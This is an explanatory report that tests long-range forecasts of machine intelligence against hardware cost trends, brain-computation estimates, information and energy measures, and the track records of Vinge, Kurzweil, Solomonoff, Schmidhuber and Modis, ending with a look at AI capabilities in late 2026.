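A slowdown in spending could delay AI considerably. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI agents have a 50 per cent chance of completing, based on how long the tasks would take a person. Between 2019 and 2025 that length doubled every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links this trend to growth in computing power and uses OpenAI's projections of its future computing power. In that model, agents complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability seven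 years later than they would if the trend simply continued. The delay depends on the assumption that discovering better methods also takes more computing power, for which the paper has only limited experimental evidence.

### How well technology trends predict

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran the out-of-sample test on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each past year, they fitted six proposed laws using only earlier cost and production data, then compared the forecasts with what came next.

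Of these laws, Moore's and Wright's matter most here. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year, while under Wright's law they fall by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but only by a small margin. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law had a very small advantage, and that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction.

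Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially over time. Suppose each doubling of production cuts costs by 20 per cent and production doubles every three years. Costs then fall by about 7 per cent a year, a steady decline of the kind Moore's law predicts. If production slows so that it doubles only every six years, Wright's law predicts a fall of less than 4 per cent a year, while Moore's law still predicts 7 per cent. The difference affects extrapolations of chip prices to 2040, because under Wright's law prices keep falling at the same rate only if customers keep buying ever more chips.

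Nagy and his colleagues measured forecast errors in powers of ten. In their fitted model, the square root of a typical error starts at about 0.17 and grows by about 0.026 a year. Ten years ahead it is 0.43, which squares to 0.185, so a typical forecast is off by a factor of 10^0.185, or about 1.5. Twenty years ahead the factor is about 3. For the 34 years from Schmidhuber's paper to 2040 it is about 13, although few of their records are long enough to test the model that far ahead.

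One of the six laws, a combination of Moore's and Wright's, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the final comparison. Its extra parameter had fitted noise, which is a risk with any flexible curve.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, added something a forecaster needs even more, a probability for each size of error. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk:

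y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + noise

Here μ is the average yearly change. Because each shock carries over into every later year, errors grow with time even when μ is exactly right. Errors in estimating μ make them grow faster still. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly noise, the variance of a forecast made τ years ahead from m past changes is roughly

K²(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The actual errors had about twice the variance their formula predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they corrected for this, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual spread well. At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

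In their 38-year record for transistors, for example, the natural logarithm of cost fell by 0.50 a year, with K at 0.24. The central forecast over ten years is therefore a fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. With the correction, the standard deviation is 1.15, so a 95 per cent range runs from about 15-fold to 1,500-fold. Coyle and Hampton's GPUs improved 27-fold per decade after 2006, inside that range, and their CPUs 8-fold after 2005, just outside it. Neither measures transistor cost exactly. Over 34 years, the same calculation gives an error factor of about 200 either way, or roughly 11 years of progress, so a threshold that the trend reaches in 2040 could easily come a decade earlier or later.

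The choice of technologies weakens these tests. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement wasn't statistically significant over the full record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A real forecaster can't know in advance which technologies to leave out. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable, which makes forecasts for computing especially uncertain.

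Other tests have had mixed results. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a fit of Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 whose error range covered every count up to 2018. Computation per dollar was already improving much more slowly by then, so a correct forecast of transistor counts did not imply a correct forecast of computation per dollar. The review also describes a study of six energy technologies in which every method underestimated the rate of progress. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer method for technologies that follow S-curves to forecast solar power in 2050. Its 90 per cent range, only 24 years ahead, is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold spread.

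None of the laws in these tests has a convergence date, though Nagy and colleagues cited evidence that information technology improves faster than exponentially over long periods, so that Moore's law holds only over short ones. But a one-off jump in the 1940s could look much the same, just as a one-off jump could in economic output.

### How much computing a brain does

Forecasters usually turn a hardware trend into a date for machine intelligence by picking an estimate of the brain's computing power and finding when computers will reach it. Moravec's 1998 estimate began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. From his work on robot vision, he judged that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do what the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he estimated its computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. This assumes that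 the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina, and that a program could replace it with as little computing.

Kurzweil scaled up from models of other brain regions, including those for hearing, and settled on 10¹⁶ to be safe. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom took on the harder question of how much computing it would take to simulate a whole brain. They estimated about 10¹⁸ operations a second if the simulation only has to reproduce the electrical spikes that neurons send one another, and 10²² if it has to reproduce electrical activity inside each cell.

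The most careful review is a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy. In one of his methods, he estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross the brain's synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software.

A card like the RTX 5090 does about 10¹⁴ operations a second for $2,000, which already matches a brain by Moravec's estimate. Kurzweil's estimate is 100 times higher. Reaching it at the same price would take about 7 years if performance grew 1,000-fold per decade, or about 25 years at 6.5-fold per decade, the GPU rate after 2015. The table gives the same calculation for the other estimates, along with the year in which a supercomputer first reached each level on the standard speed test.

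| Operations per second | First supercomputer | $2,000 card at 1,000 per decade | $2,000 card at 6.5 per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2005 | 2025 | 2025 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 2011 | 2032 | 2050 |
| 10¹⁸ (Sandberg and Bostrom, spikes) | 2022 | 2038 | 2074 |
| 10²² (Sandberg and Bostrom, cell interiors) | not yet | 2052 | 2123 |

Schmidhuber's forecast that some computers would match a brain by 2015 was right under the first two estimates of the brain's computing power and wrong under the others. Carlsmith's range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, would take 13 years to cross at Schmidhuber's 2006 rate of hardware improvement and 49 years at the recent rate. Slower improvement therefore delays the date and also widens the gap in years between forecasts that use different estimates of the brain's computing power.

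These comparisons need correct absolute levels, which are easier to get wrong than growth rates. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the axis of a chart in an earlier version of Nordhaus's study seems to differ from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude. An error like this would leave every growth rate unchanged but shift by decades the estimated date when computers match the brain's computing power.

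A computer could also match a brain's speed without matching what the brain has learned. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty. GPT-4's training took about twenty times that, and GPT-4 still couldn't do many things that an ordinary thirty-year-old can. Either the brain does more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, or it learns more from each one, perhaps because evolution had already built in some of what GPT-4 had to learn.

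### Whether software would keep up

Schmidhuber expected software to keep pace mainly because, in his view, AI had become "a real formal science" since 2000. He argued that earlier work had relied on rules of thumb, but researchers now had the first mathematical proofs about the best possible general problem solver.

The central example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, developed around 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose it has seen ten 1s in a row. A program that prints 1s forever might be 10 bits long, and one that prints ten 1s and then switches to 0s might be 15. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the first program gets 2⁵, or 32, times as much weight as the second. AIXI uses the weighted programs to predict what would follow each possible sequence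 of actions, then takes the first step of the sequence with the highest expected reward.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no procedure can work out in general which programs will ever produce an output. Schmidhuber acknowledges this and values AIXI as a yardstick. Hutter also designed a computable search method that solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best possible program, apart from a fixed amount of extra time. That extra time can be huge, and a method that needs 10⁵⁰ years before it starts still counts as optimal in this sense.

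Schmidhuber's own contribution was the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected reward. This is a strong guarantee, but useful changes to a complex program can rarely be proved useful, and he acknowledged in 2006 that no practical version existed. The closest descendant is probably the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps changes that do well in tests instead of requiring proofs.

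The third item was practical. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time, carrying its internal state forward as a memory. Training sends an error signal back through the steps and adjusts the connections. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, a hundred steps shrink it almost 40,000-fold, and the network can't learn from anything that far back. With a factor of 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) adds memory cells that carry the signal back almost unchanged, with gates that learn when to store, use or erase information. Schmidhuber reports that an LSTM learned to handle strings of a's, b's and c's in equal numbers from examples with at most ten of each, then handled strings with a thousand of each.

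### Which of these ideas led to today's systems

Of the three, LSTM had by far the most practical influence. By 2016 Google was using it for speech recognition and translation. Most of today's language models are transformers, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. Transformers use attention instead of recurrence. Attention lets each word draw directly on other words, and researchers had first added it to recurrent translation networks. Transformers also contain shortcuts that carry signals through many layers almost unchanged, much as LSTM's memory cells carry them through time.

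AIXI and the Gödel machine contributed almost nothing to how engineers build current AI systems. No one derived the transformer from AIXI, for example. AIXI did influence people, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who wrote his doctoral thesis on it under Hutter. It also gives a reason to expect good prediction to require something like understanding, which may help explain why training on text works so well.

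Schmidhuber correctly predicted that software would keep up, but his reasoning was mostly wrong. The theory developed after 2000 mattered little. LSTM, the practical method he championed, dates from 1997, and the training procedure behind both LSTM and transformers is even older.

This history gives some support to forecasting from hardware. If useful methods become practical only years later, when computers are fast enough, hardware may be the main constraint. In 2010, for example, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at Schmidhuber's laboratory set a record for reading handwritten digits using an old training method on a plain network. Their main additions were greater network size, distorted copies of the training images and graphics cards (GPUs). The transformer also fits the pattern, because it can process a whole passage at once in training, and GPUs are good at that kind of parallel work.

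In a reply printed with Schmidhuber's 2012 update, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello doubted that any of this led to general intelligence. They argued that the hard part of AI is finding the right programs, which faster computers don't supply. They saw more promise in IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, than in neural networks, and said they would take notice when a machine could debate them "extemporaneously and non-idiotically in real time". Neural networks now do that, and also write programs. The critics were right that faster chips don't guarantee better programs, but they underestimated how much of the search for programs a computer could do by training.

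Aaron Sloman's reply in the same volume has held up better. He doubted that success at reading handwriting showed much about animal or human intelligence, and asked for a robot that could assemble a toy crane from a picture. Language models grew from methods like Schmidhuber's without first passing that sort of test, so Sloman's challenge was a poor guide to what came next, but it was a fair warning that progress on one kind of task needn't carry over to physical ones.

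Software has also improved faster than chips, which a forecast based on hardware alone leaves out. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of skill at predicting text falls 2.5- to 2.8-fold a year. Over a decade, software would improve roughly 10,000- to 30,000-fold at that rate, while GPU computation per dollar would improve 6.5-fold at its 2015–2022 rate. Some of the software gain appears only in large systems, so it isn't fully separate from spending on hardware, and predicting text is a narrow measure of ability. Still, a forecaster in 2006 who correctly predicted that chips would fall far behind Schmidhuber's rate might well have greatly overestimated the time until capable AI.

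## Testing the claim on information and energy use

Some authors look beyond economies and computer chips and place AI at the end of a trend that began with the first living things or the Big Bang. One version tracks information storage from genes to hard drives, and another tracks energy flow from stars to jet aircraft. Both use physical quantities, so sceptics can check the calculations.

### Major transitions in evolution

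In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed that life became more complex through eight major evolutionary transitions. In two of the early ones, separate genes joined into chromosomes and DNA took over from RNA as the store of genetic information. Later, simple cells merged into the first complex cells, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies. The most recent was the appearance of human societies with language.

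Many of these transitions brought a new way of storing information or passing it on. Many also created a larger unit that reproduces as a whole, as an animal made of many cells does. The two changes don't always happen together; language let people pass on far more knowledge, but they still reproduce as individuals, not as a group. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, therefore distinguishes transitions that only change how information is passed on from those that also create a new unit of natural selection.

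Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp argue in *Information in the Biosphere* (2016) that digital information is bringing about the next major transition. They compare it with DNA. Computers store it, copy it with very few errors and act on it. Some files spread, such as a popular video that millions of people download, while others disappear. Programs can also combine data from many sources, much as sex combines genes. Computer viruses fit the comparison best because they copy themselves. Most other files spread because people want them, and people build the machines that hold them.

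The timeline speeds up, but not at a steady rate. Complex cells took about a billion years to evolve after DNA appeared, and animals with nervous systems took another two billion. Language followed after 500 million years, writing after 100,000 and printing after 4,500. The second interval is twice the first, while the fourth is one five-thousandth of the third. Because the intervals don't shrink by a constant factor, they can't be used to calculate a convergence date.

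### When digital storage would overtake DNA

Gillings and colleagues do give a date for a different event, when the world's digital data will rival the DNA in all living cells. They put digital storage in 2014 at 5 zettabytes, or 5 × 10²¹ bytes. For DNA they use an estimate of 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs, the units of the genetic code. Each base pair takes two bits, so a byte holds four and the DNA total is 1.325 × 10³⁷ bytes.

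DNA was therefore ahead by a factor of 2.65 × 10¹⁵. If digital storage grows by a fraction r each year, the time it needs to catch up is

years = ln(2.65 × 10¹⁵)/ln(1 + r)

The numerator is 35.5. Gillings and his colleagues give a growth rate of 30 to 38 per cent a year and a wait of about 110 years, but only growth of 38 per cent gives a wait of that length.

| Growth per year | Years from 2014 | Crossing date |
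|---|---|---|
| 38 per cent | 110 | 2124 |
| 32 per cent (doubling every 2.5 years) | 128 | 2142 |
| 30 per cent | 135 | 2149 |
| 23 per cent | 172 | 2186 |
| 10 per cent | 373 | 2387 |

The 23 per cent in the table comes from *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), which measured the growth of all stored information, including paper, film and tape. Digital storage grew faster partly because it was replacing these older media. Its share of the total rose from less than 1 per cent in the mid-1980s to 94 per cent in 2007, a shift that can't be repeated. For a forecast covering more than a century, 23 per cent is the safer guide, though even that may be too high.

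Errors in the DNA estimate matter much less. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) gives a range of 1.7 to 8.9 × 10³⁷ base pairs. At 30 per cent growth, the crossing date differs by only about six years between the two ends of that range.

The choice of what to count matters far more. Landenmark and her colleagues treat every base pair as a unique piece of information, so they count an oak tree's genome once for every cell in the tree. They justify this by arguing that even identical organisms interact with their surroundings in different ways. If we instead count one genome per species, and assume ten million species with an average of 5 billion base pairs each, the total is about 1.25 × 10¹⁶ bytes. The digital storage of 2014 was already 400,000 times larger. Digital storage therefore overtook DNA decades ago if we count one genome per species,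 but is at least a century from doing so if we count every copy.

About two-thirds of the DNA in the estimate belongs to plants, and less than 1 per cent belongs to animals. The comparison is therefore mainly between digital storage and plant DNA, which makes it an odd guide to when machine intelligence will arrive.

*Information in the Biosphere* states in its abstract that digital information "has reached a similar magnitude" to information in the biosphere, but the paper's own figures contradict this. The claim holds only for narrower comparisons. For instance, one copy of every living person's genome would fill about 10¹⁹ bytes, and digital storage in 2014 was about 500 times larger.

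Storing as much information as all DNA would also need a very different technology. A 30-terabyte hard drive weighs about 700 grams, so drives holding 1.325 × 10³⁷ bytes would weigh more than four times as much as the Moon. The DNA itself weighs about 50 billion tonnes. Gillings and colleagues accept that continued growth will need more energy or a major innovation, but they assume in calculating their date that neither need will slow growth.

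### Computing capacity and human brains

Hilbert and López also estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second in 2007. Gillings and colleagues put one human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If one instruction counts as one brain operation, those computers together matched between 64 and 6,400 brains.

Hilbert and López found that this capacity had been growing by 58 per cent a year. At that rate, sometime between 2037 and 2047 it would match the combined brains of all 6.6 billion people alive in 2007. A supporter of Schmidhuber might welcome this range because it includes 2040, but the growth rate comes from 1986 to 2007, a period that included the fastest improvement in chips on record. At 25 per cent a year, the range moves to between 2069 and 2090. The total also combines hundreds of millions of separate machines, most of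 them idle or running office software.

Comparing rates of communication gives yet another date for technology to catch up with life. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* estimates that living things transmit about 10²⁴ bits a second, roughly a billion times as much as human technology. Two-way telecommunication grew by 28 per cent a year in Hilbert and López's data, and at that rate technology would match the biosphere in about 84 years. It would still store far less information than DNA at that point.

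### Could people and AI form a new unit?

A transition might not need any particular amount of data. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that people and AI could come to depend on each other so closely that natural selection would act on the pair. Their model is the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes. The descendants of one microbe became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and can no longer live alone.

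Selection can work on pairs only if they differ, reproduce and pass on their differences. Rainey thinks society could arrange this by giving each child an AI device loaded with algorithms from the parents' devices. To show that outside rules can make selection act on a group, he reports an experiment with 60 small communities of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded half the communities and started new ones from samples of the rest. When they chose survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over after 35 rounds, but when they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, both colours survived.

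The experiment took about ten weeks, but thirty-five human generations of 25 years each would take 875 years, so selection on families and their devices is unlikely to produce much by 2040. Selection on companies might be quicker. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, suggests that a firm could store its routines and training methods in an AI system, which others could copy to start similar firms. Competition could then favour the combinations of firm and AI system that copied themselves best.

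Today's language models don't meet his conditions. Developers retrain and update them, but the models and their users don't reproduce as a unit. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the 2026 paper explains how biologists could recognise such a unit but doesn't predict that one will form. It is more cautious than Rainey's 2023 paper, which called some of these transitions "imminently realizable".

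Biologists disagree about whether humans have already been through such a transition. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model in which it happened more than 500,000 years ago, when bands of people joined into tribes with their own cultures. A new unit also need not be more intelligent than its parts. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) separates the question of whether a human–AI unit could evolve from the question of what further organisation would make it a single mind.

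### Chaisson's energy measure

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through each kilogram of a system every second. An adult who weighs 65 kilograms and eats 2,800 kilocalories a day uses about 136 watts, or about 2 watts per kilogram. The Sun gives out 4 × 10²⁶ watts but has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so its energy rate density is only 0.0002 watts per kilogram.

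These values come from Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*:

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | up to about 1 |
| Animals | 0.5 to 10 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 20 |
| Modern society | 50 |
| Machines, from early engines to jet aircraft | 10 to 3,000 |

When Chaisson plots the values against when each kind of system appeared, they rise slowly at first and then very steeply. He can score a leaf or an engine directly because his measure, unlike Modis's complexity curve, doesn't depend on the dates of later events.

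Chaisson doesn't use his rising curve to forecast machine intelligence. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson, 2012), he says he is sceptical of forecasting and considers a technological singularity no more important than many earlier milestones. He does think something more complex will eventually overtake humanity. He suspects that the curve combines many S-curves.

### Bacteria, buildings and hair dryers

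The upward trend depends on which systems go into the plot. Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, says his main graph shows "specific systems on the evolutionary path that led to humankind". Bacteria living today don't fit the trend. *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* gives an average of 190 watts per kilogram for prokaryotes, the simple cells that include bacteria, and 60 for protozoa, which are single complex cells. Chaisson ranks complex cells above simple ones, but on these averages his measure reverses that order. The prokaryote average is also nine times the figure for the human brain, although prokaryotes appeared billions of years earlier.

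The bacterial figures vary widely, and resting cells use much less energy. Even so, *Thermodynamic properties of microorganisms* lists resting strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* at 4 to 14 watts per kilogram, two to seven times the figure for a human body.

Differences in size also complicate comparisons between animals. Under Kleiber's law, a rule of thumb in biology, an animal's resting energy use grows with its mass to the power of three-quarters, so larger animals use less energy per kilogram. On that measure, a 25-gram mouse should score about seven times as high as a 65-kilogram person.

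The score for society depends on what is included in its mass. Chaisson divides the world's energy use of 19 trillion watts among 7.3 billion people, which gives each person about 2,600 watts. He gets 50 watts per kilogram only by dividing this by the weight of the people alone. But most of that energy runs through vehicles, factories and buildings. Human-made objects weigh roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes, and including them cuts society's score to about 0.02 watts per kilogram, well below that of a typical plant.

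Ken Solis, a physician who writes on big history, raises a more basic objection in *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric* (2023). He argues that the case for the measure is circular, because Chaisson never checks it against other measures of complexity. The measure also gives more efficient systems lower scores. If engineers redesign a chip to do the same work with half the power, its score halves, although the new design may well be more intricate. Chaisson himself notes that exercise can raise a person's score up to tenfold, but exercise does not make anyone ten times as complex.

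He replies that exceptions are inevitable and only the general trend matters. He also points out that biologists have no better measure. Counting genes would rank an apple, with about 57,000, far above a human, with about 22,300. This is a fair criticism of information measures, and it also weakens the comparison between digital storage and DNA. But it doesn't show that his own measure works, since both measures can be bad for different reasons.

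A high score doesn't imply intelligence. A hair dryer that weighs half a kilogram and draws 1,500 watts scores 3,000, as high as the best jet aircraft and 150 times as high as a brain. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* accepts that complex systems need a flow of energy but points out that more energy doesn't by itself make a system more complex.

### From a quantity to a date

Neither trend gives a date for machine intelligence, because a growing quantity can pass any number of thresholds and the data don't show which one matters. Using the human brain as the threshold, which seems natural, gives very different dates depending on what is measured. On Chaisson's scale, machines passed the brain's 20 watts per kilogram about a century ago or earlier, when the most intelligent machines were mechanical calculators. Digital storage per person nearly matched one estimate of a brain's storage,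 a trillion bytes, in 2014. Total computing capacity will match that of all human brains in 2037 at the earliest, if the old growth rate holds.

Both arguments also need a reason why more data or energy use should produce intelligence. The case is stronger for data, because language models learn from text and could hardly have appeared before people had put a great deal of it online. But they need only a tiny fraction of the data the world stores. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion word fragments, or roughly 50 terabytes of text. That is about a hundred-millionth of the world's digital storage in 2014, so a forecaster who tracked total storage would have learned almost nothing about when such a system would arrive.

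Energy is also an input to AI, and a shortage of electricity could slow its development. But a brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs, so its intelligence can't come from the amount of energy it uses. A forecaster would need to know how much useful thinking a machine can do with each joule, which Chaisson's measure leaves out.

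## Scoring the dated forecasts of machine intelligence

By December 2026, several forecast dates for machine intelligence had passed or were close. Scoring these forecasts requires care because most of them describe the event loosely and later summaries often change the wording.

### What the forecasters wrote

Vinge's 1993 essay made two dated claims about superhuman intelligence, both of which appear in History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*. He wrote that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the second range because AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years and he wanted to commit himself to actual dates. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website about failed predictions, marks his forecast as wrong because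 superhuman intelligence had not arrived by 2023. The website is probably right about the first claim, but the second has four years left.

Vinge also defined success broadly. He would have accepted an intelligent computer, a network that "wakes up", a biologically improved human mind, or an interface so intimate that its users counted as superhumanly intelligent. A lenient judge could say that a mathematician working with today's AI already meets the last condition. But Vinge expected the human era to end soon afterwards, which suggests he meant a much bigger change.

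A summary can also make a forecast vaguer than it was. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction underlies AIXI, described a chain of milestones ending with machines far more capable than the whole community of computer scientists. The notes to an online copy of the essay put the last milestone between 2022 and 2076, assuming that a general theory of problem solving could take 1 to 50 years. Solomonoff allowed for that range but thought 2 to 25 years much more likely.

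He allowed 5 to 10 years after the theory for machines that could read English and improve themselves, and "a few" more for human-level problem solving in fields such as mathematics and science. If "a few" means three, human-level problem solving falls between 1995 and 2023. Adding his remaining steps of 10 and 11 years puts the last milestone between 2016 and 2044, a range half as wide as the one in the notes.

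### A good date from bad numbers

Solomonoff also estimated the last milestone from hardware costs. He guessed that a computer as powerful as a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve every four years. Ten thousand of them, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would then cost about $100 million in 2025. After that, two equations describe a feedback loop:

dc/dt = R·x

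d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and x is computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. R is the share of a human-sized community that a year's spending would buy at the starting price. A is 0.173, so that costs halve every four years while c stays at 1. More researchers make computing cheaper, which lets the same spending buy more researchers, so c becomes infinite at a finite date. At $10 million a year, R is 0.1 and c becomes infinite after about 11 years, in 2036. Spending ten times as much shortens the wait to under five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to more than twenty. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and expected at least hundredfold growth instead.

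Both of Solomonoff's hardware estimates were badly wrong. In 1985, $10 million bought roughly a billion operations a second, a hundred-thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Nordhaus's data show that costs fell a thousandfold in about ten years, not the forty Solomonoff assumed. The two errors largely cancelled. In 2025, ten thousand RTX 5090 graphics cards, each about equal to a brain on Moravec's estimate, cost $20 million at list price, well within Solomonoff's budget. On Kurzweil's higher estimate, enough cards to match ten thousand brains would have cost $2 billion.

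In 1999 Kurzweil forecast that by 2019 a $4,000 computer would match the brain, which he estimated at the time to perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Allowing for inflation, that money bought about five of Nvidia's top consumer cards in 2019, which together fell short by a factor of about 300. Yet his date of 2029 for human-level AI looks more plausible now than it did in 1999. A scorer should therefore grade the trend separately from the event, because a forecast date can be right even when the trend used to reach it is wrong.

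### The scorecard

The table takes the strict reading of each forecast, so machine intelligence has to match people across most mental work.

| Forecast | What the author expected | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Human-level problem solving in mathematics, science and industry, most likely 1995–2023 | Late; met in mathematics, not across all three |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Runaway growth of machine research, about 2036 | Open |
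| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Brain-level hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s | Speed met on his estimate, memory not yet |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | Some computers match a brain's raw power by 2015 | Met on Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates |
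| Schmidhuber, 2006 | A radical change in computing by 2015 | Depends on how one dates it |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | A turning point around 2020 | No event named, so no score |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | Convergence by 2040 | Open |
| Modis, 2002 | Next turning point around 2033; he later named AI as a candidate | Ten years early, by his own dating |

Moravec's forecast covered only hardware, and he expected robots with human-level reasoning later, around 2040. He estimated the brain's memory at about 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the 32 gigabytes in an RTX 5090.

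Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has the clearest test, because he bet on it. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank high enough against the people. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, but their conversations lasted only five minutes, so Kapor could reasonably refuse to pay on that evidence. The 2045 forecast is much more demanding, since Kurzweil expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

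### One event with two dates

Whether Schmidhuber's forecast for 2015 was correct depends on how a scorer dates an invention. He dates the Web to 1990, when Berners-Lee built it and few people had heard of it. By the same rule, deep learning could be dated to AlexNet's success in 2012, which would make his forecast correct. Modis dates events from when society began to feel their effects, so he puts AI in 2023, which would make Schmidhuber's forecast eight years too early.

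His 2020 point is harder to get wrong. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, AlexNet followed in 2012, a program beat a Go champion in 2016, the transformer appeared in 2017, GPT-3 in 2020, and ChatGPT in 2022. Any date from 2011 to 2022 is within two years of one of these events, so a forecast that "something big" would happen in AI around a given date in that period could hardly fail.

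Modis dates AI to 28 years after the Internet. His bell curve had predicted a gap of 38 years, and the exponential he rejected had predicted 14, so the bell curve was closer, though neither was very accurate. He named AI as a candidate in 2022, when language models were already attracting attention.

A stricter test of Schmidhuber's halving rule is coming soon. The next break in his computing series is due in 2027, and before that year begins, someone could still write down what would count as a break.

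### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has made far more dated predictions than the others. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009, marking 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. By his count, 86 per cent were entirely or essentially correct.

Other graders were much harsher. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book into 172 statements and had volunteers grade them on a five-point scale. Roughly two-fifths of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and about as many were "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. More than half the verdicts were outright "false", and only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". The programmer Dan Luu, who graded several futurists in 2022, gave Kurzweil 7 per cent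 for accuracy.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a rival forecaster's score on the same statements. Getting 40 per cent right would be impressive if each prediction had seemed to have a one-in-ten chance, but poor if most people had expected them all to come true. The statements also overlap, so one mistaken belief about wearable displays, for example, can make several wrong at once. The drop in accuracy between the 2009 and 2019 predictions is more informative, because the same book and much the same method did markedly worse at twenty years than at ten, and the book's forecast for 2029 looks thirty years ahead.

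### What AI can do in late 2026

How promising the open forecasts look depends on the abilities of current AI, which are very uneven and strongest in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026. That month OpenAI published an AI system's proposed solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

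AI research matters more to the convergence argument, since Good's intelligence explosion and Solomonoff's loop both require machines that can do it. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

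In November OpenAI published a second report, subtitled "The jagged frontier", on where the agents remain weak. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Work done without human help | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person two to four hours | 46 per cent in October, 23 per cent in March |
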